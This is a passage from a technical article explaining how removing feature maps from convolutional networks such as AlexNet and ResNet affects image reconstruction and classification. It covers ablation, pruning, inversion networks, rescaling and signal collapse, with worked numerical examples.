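# Removing feature maps from convolutional networks: what happens to the representation and to performance

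## What does it mean to remove a feature map, and how is the damage measured?

A convolutional neural network, used mostly on images, passes small filters over its input, and each later convolutional layer passes its own filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one feature map, or channel, which is a two-dimensional grid of responses. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012, has between 96 and 384 feature maps in each of its five convolutional layers.

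Researchers remove feature maps either to find out what the maps contribute or to reduce the computation a network needs. For the first purpose they use ablation, which means silencing some units and measuring the effect on the output. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) describe this method, which neuroscience and machine learning share, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. A unit here is a whole feature map in a convolutional layer or one neuron in a fully connected layer. For the second purpose researchers use pruning, which deletes filters permanently. The two traditions use different procedures and different measures, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

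### How a layer makes feature maps

A grey image is a grid of numbers. A kernel is a much smaller grid of weights, say 3×3, which slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products to get one entry of the output grid (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The weights stay the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. A 3×3 kernel fits into a 5×5 image in nine places, which gives a 3×3 output. Adding a border of zeros around the image keeps the output at 5×5.

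A colour image has three input channels (red, green and blue), so a filter needs three kernels, one for each. The layer adds their three results position by position, then adds a constant, the bias. For filter $k$, with kernels $F$, bias $b$ and input channels $X_c$:

$$Z^{(k)}_{i,j} = b^{(k)} + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\,X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}$$

The next layer does the same with the feature maps as its input channels. If the first layer has four maps, every filter in the second has four kernels, one per map, and sums their outputs. The loss of a map first takes effect in this sum.

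Two more operations usually follow the convolution. The second of them is the simpler: ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$. Before it comes batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of one feature map's values, over all positions and many images. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns for each map. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored values estimated from the training data. The fact that these stored values are fixed matters a great deal when maps are removed.

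### Taking one map out of four

Suppose a layer has four feature maps and the next layer uses 1×1 kernels. At one position, the maps have the values 2, 1, 2 and 4. One filter in the next layer has the weights 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the maps contribute 2, −1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. Let the stored mean be 1 and the stored variance 4, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and ignore $\epsilon$. Batch normalisation then gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

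Setting the fourth map to zero lowers the sum to 2 and the output to 0.5. Removing the second map instead would raise the sum to 5 and the output to 2, so a removal can either raise or lower later activations. The removal affects every position and every filter in the next layer in this way, with each filter applying its own weights, and the changes then pass to later layers.

The stored mean is also out of date. If the fourth map averages 1 over the dataset, it used to add 0.5 to this sum on average. Removing it lowers the true mean from 1 to 0.5, but batch normalisation still subtracts 1. This part of the damage comes from miscalibration rather than a loss of information about the image.

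The effect also depends on whether the weights or the activations are set to zero. Setting the fourth filter's *weights* to zero while keeping its batch normalisation can leave the map with nonzero values. If the map's stored mean is −2 and its variance is 4 (again with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$), a convolution output of 0 becomes (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so the "removed" map has the value 1 everywhere. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, avoid this by clamping the activations instead of changing the weights. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, avoid it by deleting the filter, its batch-normalisation weights and its map, along with the next layer's kernels that are applied to that map.

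In a plain network with no further training, deleting a filter and the next layer's kernels that act on its feature map gives exactly the same output as setting the map to zero, since kernels applied to zeros contribute nothing. Only deletion saves computation, however. Removing one filter of four cuts the computation in both layers by a quarter.

Removing a map is more awkward in residual networks because their shortcuts add a block's input, map by map, to its output, so the two must match. To delete a map from the last layer of a block, Li and colleagues must also delete the corresponding map on the shortcut. Zeroing only the block's own map before the addition leaves the shortcut's map in place.

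### Choices that make experiments differ

Two experiments can both remove "half the features" and have little else in common.

The most basic distinction is between removing single entries and removing whole maps. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, set half of the individual entries in a layer's output to zero. After pooling, the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 maps of 6×6, or 9,216 entries. Randomly removing half the entries leaves about 18 of the 36 positions in every map, so every filter still contributes, whereas removing 128 whole maps eliminates the output of 128 filters everywhere in the image. Removing whole maps should probably do more damage, because neighbouring positions in a map often have related values, so the entries that survive random removal give some information about the missing ones. In a fully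 connected layer there is no such distinction, since each unit is a single entry. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) instead removes individual kernels, each of which links one map to one map of the next layer. This leaves the source map intact and available to the other filters.

Then there is the order of removal. It may be random, or it may follow a ranking, and a ranking can be made afresh for each image or fixed once for all of them. In one variant Dosovitskiy and Brox drop the least active half of the non-zero entries, which is a different set for each picture. Li and colleagues rank filters once, by the sum of their absolute weights, with no images at all, and the lowest-ranked filters then go for every image. A fixed ranking will remove a usually quiet map even on the rare image where it responds strongly. A fresh ranking spares it there. But the network has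 to compute every map before anyone can rank the activations, so this saves nothing on the layer in question, and the choice of survivors itself depends on the image and so carries some information about it. (Whether any importance score finds the right maps is a separate matter.)

Morcos and colleagues count a feature map as removed when its value no longer depends on the input. The activation can therefore be replaced with zero, the map's mean over the training set, or any other constant. In the example above, replacing the 4 with the mean, 1, gives an output of 0.75, while replacing it with zero gives 0.5. A value far outside the map's usual range could do damage of its own. Some experiments also rescale the remaining activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox multiply them by a common factor so that the whole feature vector keeps its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).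 For the four numbers in the example alone, the factor would be 5/3. Both the replacement value and the rescaling can change the result.

The remaining choice is what to do with the later layers. Morcos and colleagues keep the old weights in these layers and feed them the damaged input. Li and colleagues fine-tune for a quarter as many epochs as the original training took. A third option is to discard the later layers and train a linear probe, a method from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe takes the features $h$ of one layer, computes $Wh+b$, and turns the result into class probabilities. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network underneath. Alain and Bengio designed probes for intact networks, but probes can also be used on the maps that remain after a removal.

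### The measures

To measure how much of the picture survives, Dosovitskiy and Brox train an inversion network, a second network that takes a layer's features and predicts the original image. Their normalised reconstruction error is the average of

$$\frac{\lVert x_i - f(\Phi(x_i))\rVert_2}{N}$$

over a set of test images, where $x_i$ is an image, $\Phi(x_i)$ its features, $f$ the inversion network, and $N$ the average distance between two images in the test set. Zero means a perfect copy. The top of the scale is less obvious. An error of 1 means that the reconstruction is as far from the original as another image typically is, but a lazy guess does better than that: the average of all images, offered every time, would score about 0.7, because the typical distance between two images is about √2 times the distance from an image to the average. So 0.7 is already close to no information. The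 measure also works pixel by pixel, and a sharp edge slightly out of place can cost more than a blur.

Accuracy is the share of images that the network puts in the right class. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its five best guesses. Some papers measure accuracy on the training images and others on new ones. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. If a removal cuts that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy does not change because the right class is still the most probable. The change in loss is often more useful for measuring the removal of a single map, which may hardly affect accuracy.

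Overall accuracy can also fall very little when the damage is concentrated in a few classes. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a network that goes from getting every example of one class right to getting them all wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish the drop in overall accuracy from the largest drop for any one class.

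Removing the maps one after another produces a cumulative ablation curve, which plots accuracy against the share of maps removed. It starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. Morcos and colleagues average the curve over several random orders, so that the result doesn't depend on a single order, and then summarise it by the normalised area beneath it. A large area means a robust network, but curves with different shapes can have the same area. For example, a network that keeps full accuracy until half its maps are gone and then drops to chance has the same area as one whose accuracy declines in a straight line.

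The last measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the representations themselves. It scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between images in one set of features match those in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

After feature maps are removed from a layer, it may still be possible to reconstruct the image, classify it with the existing network, or train a new classifier, but none of these guarantees the other two.

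An image can be reconstructible from a layer's features even when the network can no longer classify it. Shuffling the layer's channels into a different, fixed order loses no information, so an inversion network or a probe trained on the shuffled features would do as well as before. The network's own later layers would fail, because each kernel would be applied to the wrong map. Removing a map can have a milder version of the same effect, as the stale mean in the four-channel example shows.

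A network can also classify an image correctly from features that retain too little to reconstruct it well. Naming one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas an input to AlexNet has more than 150,000 pixel values. Features that retained only the class would allow perfect classification, but the best reconstruction from them would be an average picture of the class.

Alain and Bengio give the general reason. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing cannot add information about the input. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, and $Y$ from $X$, then $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information. A reduced set of features therefore never holds more information about the image than the full set. But information may be present in a form that a given reader cannot use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the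 raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph would help a person react to the lion in time.

A linear probe on an early layer may do badly even with every map in place, so the fair comparison is with a probe on the same layer intact. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is gone. An inversion network trained on intact features may fail on reduced ones because its training included no such input. Because it has learned what photographs look like, it may also reconstruct a lawn as green even if the surviving features carry no colour information.

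Fine-tuning supports a weaker claim than any of the three. When Li and colleagues retrain a pruned network, the remaining filters can change, and they may relearn from the training images what the deleted filters supplied. Recovered accuracy therefore shows that a smaller network can do the task, but not that the surviving maps already held the necessary information when the others were removed.

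## How much of the image can still be reconstructed after features are removed?

The main evidence comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who trained inversion networks to reconstruct images from AlexNet's features, damaged the features in several ways and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. The reconstruction error depends on the inversion network as well as on the features.

### What an inversion network learns

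AlexNet stays frozen throughout. Training adjusts only the weights of the inversion network $f$, to reduce the mean squared error between an image $x$ and its reconstruction from one layer's features $\phi$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-f(\phi)\rVert_2^2$$

Many different images can give the same feature vector, or nearly the same one. For a given vector $\phi_0$, the output with the lowest expected error is $\mathbb{E}[x\mid\phi=\phi_0]$, the average of all natural images that produce $\phi_0$, with common images counting for more. To see why, call this average $m$ and let $a$ be any output. Over the images that share $\phi_0$,

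$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-a\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-m\rVert_2^2+\lVert m-a\rVert_2^2$$

The spread of the images around their mean $m$ doesn't depend on the network's output $a$, so the average squared error is lowest when $a=m$. Suppose that two equally common images share a feature vector and differ in a single pixel, which is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. If the network outputs the mean, 0.5, for that pixel, the squared error is 0.09 for both images. If it outputs 0.2, the squared error is 0 for one image and 0.36 for the other, an average of 0.18.

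So the blur in a reconstruction is informative. The picture is sharp where the features settle what was there and blurred where they leave it open. (A real network, with limited size and training, only approximates the average.)

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate network to invert each of AlexNet's eight layers. CONV1 to CONV5 are convolutional, FC6 and FC7 are fully connected with 4,096 units each, and FC8 outputs one score for each of the 1,000 classes. The inversion networks enlarge small feature maps in steps. Each step places every value in the corner of a 2×2 block of zeros, then fills the gaps with a 5×5 convolution.

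When no features are removed, reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very similar to the original image, but they lose more fine detail the deeper the layer. The reconstruction error roughly doubles between CONV5 and FC6. Even from FC8, the inversion network recovers the colours and the rough position of large objects.

An inversion network can use what it learned from photographs to fill in what the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this when they inverted hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale images. The reconstructions often had the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees, though people sometimes stayed grey and a colour was occasionally wrong. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a different pretrained decoding network could produce a rough, very noisy glimpse of an image even from Gaussian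 random input.

### Searching for an image instead

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, train no second network. They start from random noise and change the pixels by gradient descent until the new image has nearly the same features $\Phi_0$ as the original. Leaving aside a scaling of the pixels, they look for

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert_2^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

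where $R$ penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks*, an earlier version of their paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) formally distinguish their method from Mahendran and Vedaldi's. They look for a function $f$ with $f(\Phi(x))\approx x$, so the output should resemble the original image. Mahendran and Vedaldi search for an image $x^*$ with $\Phi(x^*)\approx\Phi_0$, so only its features have to match the target features $\Phi_0$. When many images share a feature vector, the search finds one of them, while the inversion network gives their average.

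Images found by search look sharper than those produced by a trained network, but in the higher layers they can have the wrong colours and put objects in the wrong places. Mahendran and Vedaldi matched the FC8 features to within 8.5% on average, but the resulting pictures show only fragments of the original scene. The trained network is better for measuring how much of a particular image remains after features are removed, because its error is measured against that image.

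### Zeroing half of AlexNet's features

Dosovitskiy and Brox damaged each layer's features in two basic ways. Dropout set a random 50% of the entries to zero. Binarisation set all the non-zero entries to one common value, so that 0, 3, 0, 4 would become roughly 0, 3.5, 0, 3.5. (In FC8, the only layer with negative entries, binarisation kept the signs.) Both methods kept the Euclidean norm of the vector unchanged, which gave the best results among the options they tried. They then fed the damaged features into the inversion network they had trained on intact ones.

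Dropout raised the error more than binarisation did, even in FC6 and FC7, where AlexNet's own training had used dropout. Binarisation hardly changed the reconstruction in FC7, and especially in FC6. For this inversion network, which FC6 units are active is therefore nearly as informative as how active they are. That may be why random dropout is so harmful there. If the information lies in the pattern of active and inactive units, setting an active unit to zero corrupts the pattern, because the inversion network cannot distinguish a deleted unit from an inactive one.

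They also combined the two operations, dropping either a random 50% of the activations or the least active 50% of the non-zero ones before binarising the rest. Dropping the least active ones raised the error much less than dropping random ones, and in most layers even lowered it compared with dropping none.

This result applies only to binarised features, because Dosovitskiy and Brox plot the removal of the least active entries only for those. "Dropping nothing" therefore has to mean keeping every entry of the binarised vector, not using the intact vector. Binarisation exaggerates weak entries, raising an activation of 0.01 to the same level as an activation of 5, and deleting the weak entries first prevents this. In the intact vector, they have their true, small values and may help reconstruction, so the result doesn't show that half of the active features are useless or harmful.

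Deleting the weaker half of the entries before binarising also preserves some information about their size. The resulting vector records which entries were in the stronger half, whereas plain binarisation records only which were above zero. The lower error is therefore compatible with every original value being useful.

FC6 and FC7 behave differently from the other layers. Removing a random half of their entries before binarising made the reconstruction substantially worse, while removing the least active half made it only slightly worse. Binarisation alone had barely worsened the reconstruction in these layers, so there was little damage for removing the weak entries to undo. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the exact values in FC6 and FC7 matter little for the reconstruction but indicate how important each feature is. This is the best evidence in the study that weakly active units can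 be removed with little harm to the reconstruction, though only when they are selected separately for each image.

### The same layers, trained for another purpose

AlexNet's tolerance to binarisation depends on how the network is trained, not just on its architecture. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, in which the AlexNet part could change its weights to help with reconstruction. With intact features, the autoencoders reconstructed images from the higher layers much better than the frozen network did, and almost perfectly from CONV5. But they were very sensitive to perturbations of the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that the binary code emerges only from training with the classification objective and dropout, although their comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

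A representation can hold more of the image and yet lose more of it when features are removed, so the reconstruction error with all features present is a poor guide to the error after a removal. That starting error also depends on how the network was trained. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) reconstructed images from the CONV5 features of two AlexNets, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes), using the same inversion network design for both. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure where higher is better, was 17.6 decibels for the normal network and 19.9 for the adversarially trained one, or roughly 40% less squared error. With VGG-16, a deeper network, the adversarially trained version also gave better reconstructions, even though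 its classification accuracy on ordinary images was only 48.7%, against 65.0% for the normal version.

### The five largest class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox tried a more selective removal in FC8. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue version. AlexNet's top class was different for each picture (pomegranate, Granny Smith apple and croquet ball), always with a probability of at least 0.93. They then reconstructed each picture from all 1,000 scores, from the five largest with the rest set to zero, and from the other 995 with the five largest set to zero.

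Reconstructions from the full set of class scores reproduced the colour precisely. Their quality depended mostly on the many small scores and little on the five largest. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call this sort of information "dark knowledge", because the small probabilities of the classes that a network does not predict contain more information about an image than the prediction does. For instance, an apple and a croquet ball of the same colour might have many of the same small scores.

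The FC8 result shows that the top five scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good reconstruction. This seems to reverse the pattern in FC6 and FC7, where the strongest entries mattered most. But the FC8 comparison is between 5 entries and 995, so it leaves open whether a single large score carries more or less information than a single small one. FC8 also has no ReLU, so a score of zero is an ordinary value and does not mark a unit as inactive, as it does in FC6 and FC7. Setting 995 scores to zero therefore gives the inversion network a very unusual input.

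### Lost information or unfamiliar input

The same problem affects all these experiments to some degree, since the inversion networks had seen only intact features in training. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the features after a removal. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-f(\tilde\phi)\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde\phi]\rVert_2^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde\phi]-f(\tilde\phi)\rVert_2^2$$

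The term with $x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde\phi]$ is the error that remains even in the best possible reconstruction from the reduced features, so it measures missing information. The other term measures how far the actual inversion network falls short of that reconstruction. Removing features can increase both terms, and the experiment measures only their combined effect.

An inversion network can reconstruct an image poorly even when the remaining features contain all the original information. As an artificial example, suppose two entries always equal the brightness $b$ of some patch, and the network has learned to output their average. If one entry is set to zero, the network outputs $b/2$, so the patch comes out too dark even though the other entry still equals $b$. Rescaling the remaining entry to preserve the norm would correct part of this error. A network trained on the reduced features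 would learn to copy the remaining entry.

The errors that Dosovitskiy and Brox report after dropout are upper limits on the error that the best possible inversion network would leave. Training a new inversion network, either for one fixed set of surviving maps or on many random removals, would give a more accurate estimate. If the error fell nearly to its level with all maps intact, the surviving features would have to contain, in some form, most of the information that the deleted ones had supplied. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a reconstruction network on the features of a frozen encoder by minimising a reconstruction loss, and the same method could be used unchanged on features with maps missing.

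If the error stayed high after retraining, the result would be harder to interpret, since a larger inversion network might still succeed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines this with networks that reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from that layer's output. In layers with a real bottleneck, wider networks kept recovering more, so the paper reports its figures as lower bounds on what can be recovered. Comparisons between models were more stable than the figures themselves, and the difference between trained and untrained models kept its sign in 18 of 20 cases when the widest network replaced the linear one. For removal experiments, this is a reason to compare intact and reduced features using the same type of inversion network and to put less weight on either error alone. The linear network also has an exact solution that needs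 no gradient descent, so refitting it for many sets of surviving maps should take little compute.

Privacy research has used a test similar to the retraining test. *Privacy-Preserving Feature Coding for Machines* (2022) compresses the features of YOLOv5m, an object detector, into a smaller set, using a compressor trained to make the input difficult to reconstruct. To imitate an attacker, the study trains a new inversion network from scratch on the compressed features. Its reconstructions were 1.4 decibels worse than those from the original features, which is nearly 40% more squared error, and 2.5 decibels worse on a version of the measure that emphasises edges. The new network therefore came fairly close to the original quality despite the compressor's training. These results cannot be applied directly to deleting feature maps, because the compressor mixes features into new ones and selects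 which information to keep, while deletion does neither.

### Entries and whole maps

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed single entries, so they never removed a whole feature map from the convolutional layers. Their result therefore applies directly to removing units only in the fully connected layers.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from only some of AlexNet's feature maps. The network's early layers contain two groups of maps that do not interact until after the second layer. Reconstructions from one group mainly show colour, and those from the other show sharper edges and differences in brightness, so removing whole maps took away a particular kind of information. When they instead kept all the maps but only the central 5×5 positions, they recovered only the region around the centre of the image. Randomly dropping entries removes neither a particular kind of information nor a whole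 region, so it is probably one of the least damaging ways to remove half of a convolutional layer.

The search method also avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, because it can look for an image that matches the surviving maps and ignore the removed ones. The result for the two groups therefore depends on what the surviving maps respond to and on the smoothness penalty, not on an inversion network's training. However, the only evidence is a few example pictures, with no measured error.

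There is some evidence that, when few features are missing, it matters little whether they are individual entries or whole maps. *Mobile-Cloud Inference for Collaborative Intelligence* (2023) concerns systems in which a phone computes the early layers and sends the features to a server, and some of the data may get lost on the way. It tested ResNet-34 with several ways of filling the gaps, such as zeros or each value's average over a dataset. These methods performed roughly the same whether random entries or entire channels were missing. Accuracy fell by 0.2% with 5% of the features missing, by 2% with 10% missing and by 5% with 20% missing. The tests measured classification at small losses, so they cannot show that losing entries or maps would also affect image reconstruction about equally at 50%.

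### What a single deep channel shows

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, isolates one channel at a time and renders it as a picture.

The image first runs forward through a frozen network. Shu takes the chosen channel's map at a deep stage, sets all the other channels to zero, and sends the result backward. At each step, the method multiplies the signal by the transpose of the network's derivatives for that particular image, as backpropagation does. Without any correction, the picture for channel $c$ is

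$$\nabla_X\,\tfrac12\lVert h_c(X)\rVert_2^2$$

where $h_c(X)$ is the channel's map for image $X$. This is the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the channel's squared activation. It looks little like the input. Shu therefore adds correctors at the boundaries between the network's stages and near its input. Each one subtracts the mean of every plane of the signal, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. A weighted sum of the channels' pictures gives the full reconstruction:

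$$\widehat X=\sum_c E_c\,\widetilde V_c$$

Here $\widetilde V_c$ is the corrected picture for channel $c$, and $E_c$ is the channel's share of the total average absolute activation. Training adjusts only the scales and offsets to bring $\widehat X$ close to the input.

In four convolutional networks, images reconstructed from single deep channels, even weakly active ones, showed the whole scene, including the object and its background. The images differed in texture, colour and which regions they emphasised. Shu calls this organisation holographic.

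Shu measures how much the channel pictures have in common by finding, for each image, the one picture that accounts for the most energy across all of them when each channel may scale it up or down. This common picture accounted for an average of 77.4% of the energy with ConvNeXt-Base on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and 95.9% with ResNet-50 on a dataset of pet photographs. In control tests with shuffled or randomised signals, the highest shares were 15.2% and 19.7%.

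Shu then subtracted the average of all the channel pictures from each one (channel-centring). The shares fell to 13.4% for the birds and 24.1% for the pets, compared with 14.7% and 20.1% for the strongest controls. The channels therefore have essentially one average picture of the scene in common. Without it, the bird pictures have no more of a dominant common pattern than the controls, and the pet pictures have only slightly more.

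When Shu averages the channels' similarities over many images before extracting the common component, its share is only 20.9%. This can happen if channels carry the scene with different strengths or signs in different images. But the sharp fall after centring implies that nearly all channels carry it about equally within an image, in which case averaging first should make little difference. The reported similarity between pairs of channel pictures, 0.18 to 0.21, also fits the lower share better. Unless these figures come from a different set of pictures, they conflict with the main result.

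The remaining controls compare trained correctors with untrained and randomly set ones. Shu measured how evenly the energy of a channel picture spreads over the image, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. For the birds, the trained correctors gave 0.894, the untrained ones 0.869 and the random ones 0.870. Wide coverage therefore does not require training and is a poor indicator of what the scene contains. Training did affect how closely the reconstruction resembled the input. Structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.378 with trained correctors but only 0.014 with untrained ones and 0.015 with random ones.

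Shu also trained correctors with a penalty for spreading energy widely. For the birds, a weak penalty lowered the spread from 0.894 to 0.739, and structural similarity rose to 0.472. For the pets, both spread and similarity fell slightly. Channel pictures with noticeably less spread can therefore produce reconstructions of about the same quality, so how much of the scene a single channel appears to contain depends partly on how the correctors are trained.

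A more basic difficulty in applying this result to removal is that the backward pass uses the network's derivatives at the original image, which contain a great deal of information about that image. In a network with ReLU, the derivative is 1 where a unit is active and 0 where it is not, so the backward pass uses the pattern of active units in all the earlier layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that such a pattern was almost enough to reconstruct an image from FC6. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they had already made a similar objection to DeconvNet, an older visualisation method that also uses information from intermediate layers and so does not invert the chosen features alone.

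In ResNet-50, a single map in the last stage contains 7×7 = 49 numbers for a standard input, while the image contains about 150,000. The detailed scene in the channel's picture can hardly come from those 49 numbers. An inversion network given only that map would not have the derivatives, and neither do the later layers of a classifier after the other maps are removed. Shu deletes channels in other experiments, but these measure classification, not reconstruction.

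## Why does rescaling what remains change the result?

Removing a feature map can destroy information about the image, and it can also leave the remaining activations at the wrong scale for the next layer. Rescaling corrects only the second problem, so if it restores accuracy, the information needed for that accuracy was still in the network.

Suppose two maps always have the same value, 3 for one image and 1 for another. A filter in the next layer adds them, subtracts 4 and applies ReLU. This gives 2 and −2 before ReLU, and 2 and 0 after it. If one map is removed, the values before ReLU are −1 and −3, and ReLU turns both into 0. The next layer's output is then the same for both images, even though the remaining map still differs between them. Doubling the remaining map restores the original outputs, but no factor could restore them if the two maps were unrelated.

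The scale matters here because of the constant, −4. In a network with only convolutions and ReLUs, and no constants, halving one layer's activations would halve every class score and leave the classes in the same order. But most networks add constants in every layer, either biases or batch normalisation's stored mean and learned shift, and these don't shrink with the activations.

### Keeping the norm

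The simplest correction is the common factor that Dosovitskiy and Brox used to preserve the norm of AlexNet's damaged features. For a feature vector $h$ and a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, the rescaled vector is

$$\tilde h=\frac{\lVert h\rVert_2}{\lVert m\odot h\rVert_2}\,(m\odot h)$$

The vector (6, 3, 2, 1) has a norm of about 7.07. Keeping the two largest entries, 6 and 3, leaves a norm of 6.71, so restoring the original norm means multiplying them by 1.05. Keeping 3 and 1 leaves a norm of only 3.16, and the factor rises to 2.24. Rescaling therefore has little effect when only weak features are removed, but it greatly amplifies the weak features that remain after strong ones are removed.

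Dropout, as commonly used in training, instead multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share removed, regardless of which entries remain. If half are removed, the factor is 2. This preserves the sum of the entries on average. There are six ways to keep two of the four entries above. Doubling the kept entries gives a sum of 18 for (6, 3) and 8 for (3, 1), but the average over all six pairs is 12, the original sum.

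The two rules can give quite different scaling factors. Removing a random half of the entries in a long vector roughly halves its squared norm, so a factor of about √2, or 1.41, preserves the norm, while a factor of 2 preserves the expected sum. The factor 1.41 leaves the expected sum at 71% of its original value, and the factor 2 roughly doubles the original squared norm. Which of these does more harm depends on the next layer. The size of a filter's output follows the sum of the entries if its weights are mostly positive, but follows the norm more closely if positive and negative weights are about equally common.

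Computing the norm-preserving factor requires the intact vector, as does making a new ranking for each image. The factor also contains a little information about the removed features because it depends on the original norm, but this is probably negligible when the vector has thousands of entries.

### Signal collapse

Rescaling one layer by a common factor doesn't help when every layer has lost something. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) explains how small losses in each layer can add up until the network gives nearly every image the same answer. The paper studies removing single weights, usually those with the smallest absolute values (magnitude pruning), but the same argument applies to whole maps.

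Let $X=\sum_i w_iH_i$ be one of the sums that a layer passes to batch normalisation, where the $H_i$ are the layer's inputs. If the inputs are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_i)$$

Every term is zero or positive, so deleting a weight can only lower the variance. Batch normalisation would correct this if it divided by the new standard deviation, but it still divides by the stored one from the intact network. Its output therefore has too little variance, by the same ratio. The next layer receives this weaker signal and loses some more of it. If layer $\ell$ keeps a share $\eta_\ell$ of the variance, the final layer $L$ has

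$$\mathrm{Var}^{\text{pruned}}_L=\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\eta_\ell\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}^{\text{intact}}_L$$

With $\eta_\ell=0.9$ in each of 25 layers, the product is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The standard deviation falls to 27% of its old value. (Saikumar and Varghese define $\eta_\ell$ as the ratio of a layer's variance to that of the intact network. That ratio already includes the losses in earlier layers, so the product is correct only if $\eta_\ell$ stands for the additional loss in each layer.)

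ReLU can make the problem worse. Suppose a map's values after batch normalisation follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of them are above zero and pass through the ReLU. If the standard deviation falls to 0.27 and the mean stays at −1, only about 0.01% pass through.

Saikumar and Varghese found this kind of decline in practice. In MobileNet, a small network trained on ImageNet, the variance stayed close to its original level when they removed 40% of the weights. With 90% removed, it was below a tenth of that level after layer 22. When ResNet-20, a small residual network, lost 90% of its weights, it put over 99.4% of test images from CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small pictures in ten classes) into a single class. One would expect this if the constants had come to dominate the signal.

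Their measure of variance is rather crude, though, because it pools all the values in a layer and so includes differences between channels as well as differences between images. A layer whose channels had different constant values would still show some variance, even if it gave the same output for every image.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent and have zero mean. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is above zero unless the map is always inactive. This doesn't affect the variance formula, because the variance of a sum doesn't depend on the means of its terms. But the nonzero mean is why removing a map leaves batch normalisation's stored mean out of date, as in the earlier four-channel example.

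Whether the inputs are independent matters more. Suppose they all have the same variance and the same positive weight. If they are independent, removing half of them leaves half the variance of the weighted sum. If they are perfectly correlated, removing half of them halves the sum for every image, which leaves a quarter of the variance. Even weak correlation has a large effect when there are many inputs. With 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, removing half leaves 27% of the variance.

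Removing maps can also raise the variance. If two identical maps have weights of 1 and −1, they cancel out, and deleting one leaves the other's contribution in the sum. Trained filters have weights of both signs, so removal doesn't necessarily cause signal collapse, and finding out whether it does requires measuring each network.

Removing whole maps should reduce the variance more than removing single weights. If a layer's weights are normally distributed around zero, the half with the smallest magnitudes contributes 7% of the sum of squares. With independent inputs of equal variance, deleting that half would leave 93% of the output variance, close to the 0.9 in the example. Deleting a map removes every weight that the next layer applies to it, including the large ones. Removing a random half of the maps in every layer would roughly halve the variance at each layer, leaving about 3% after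 five layers.

### Re-estimating the statistics

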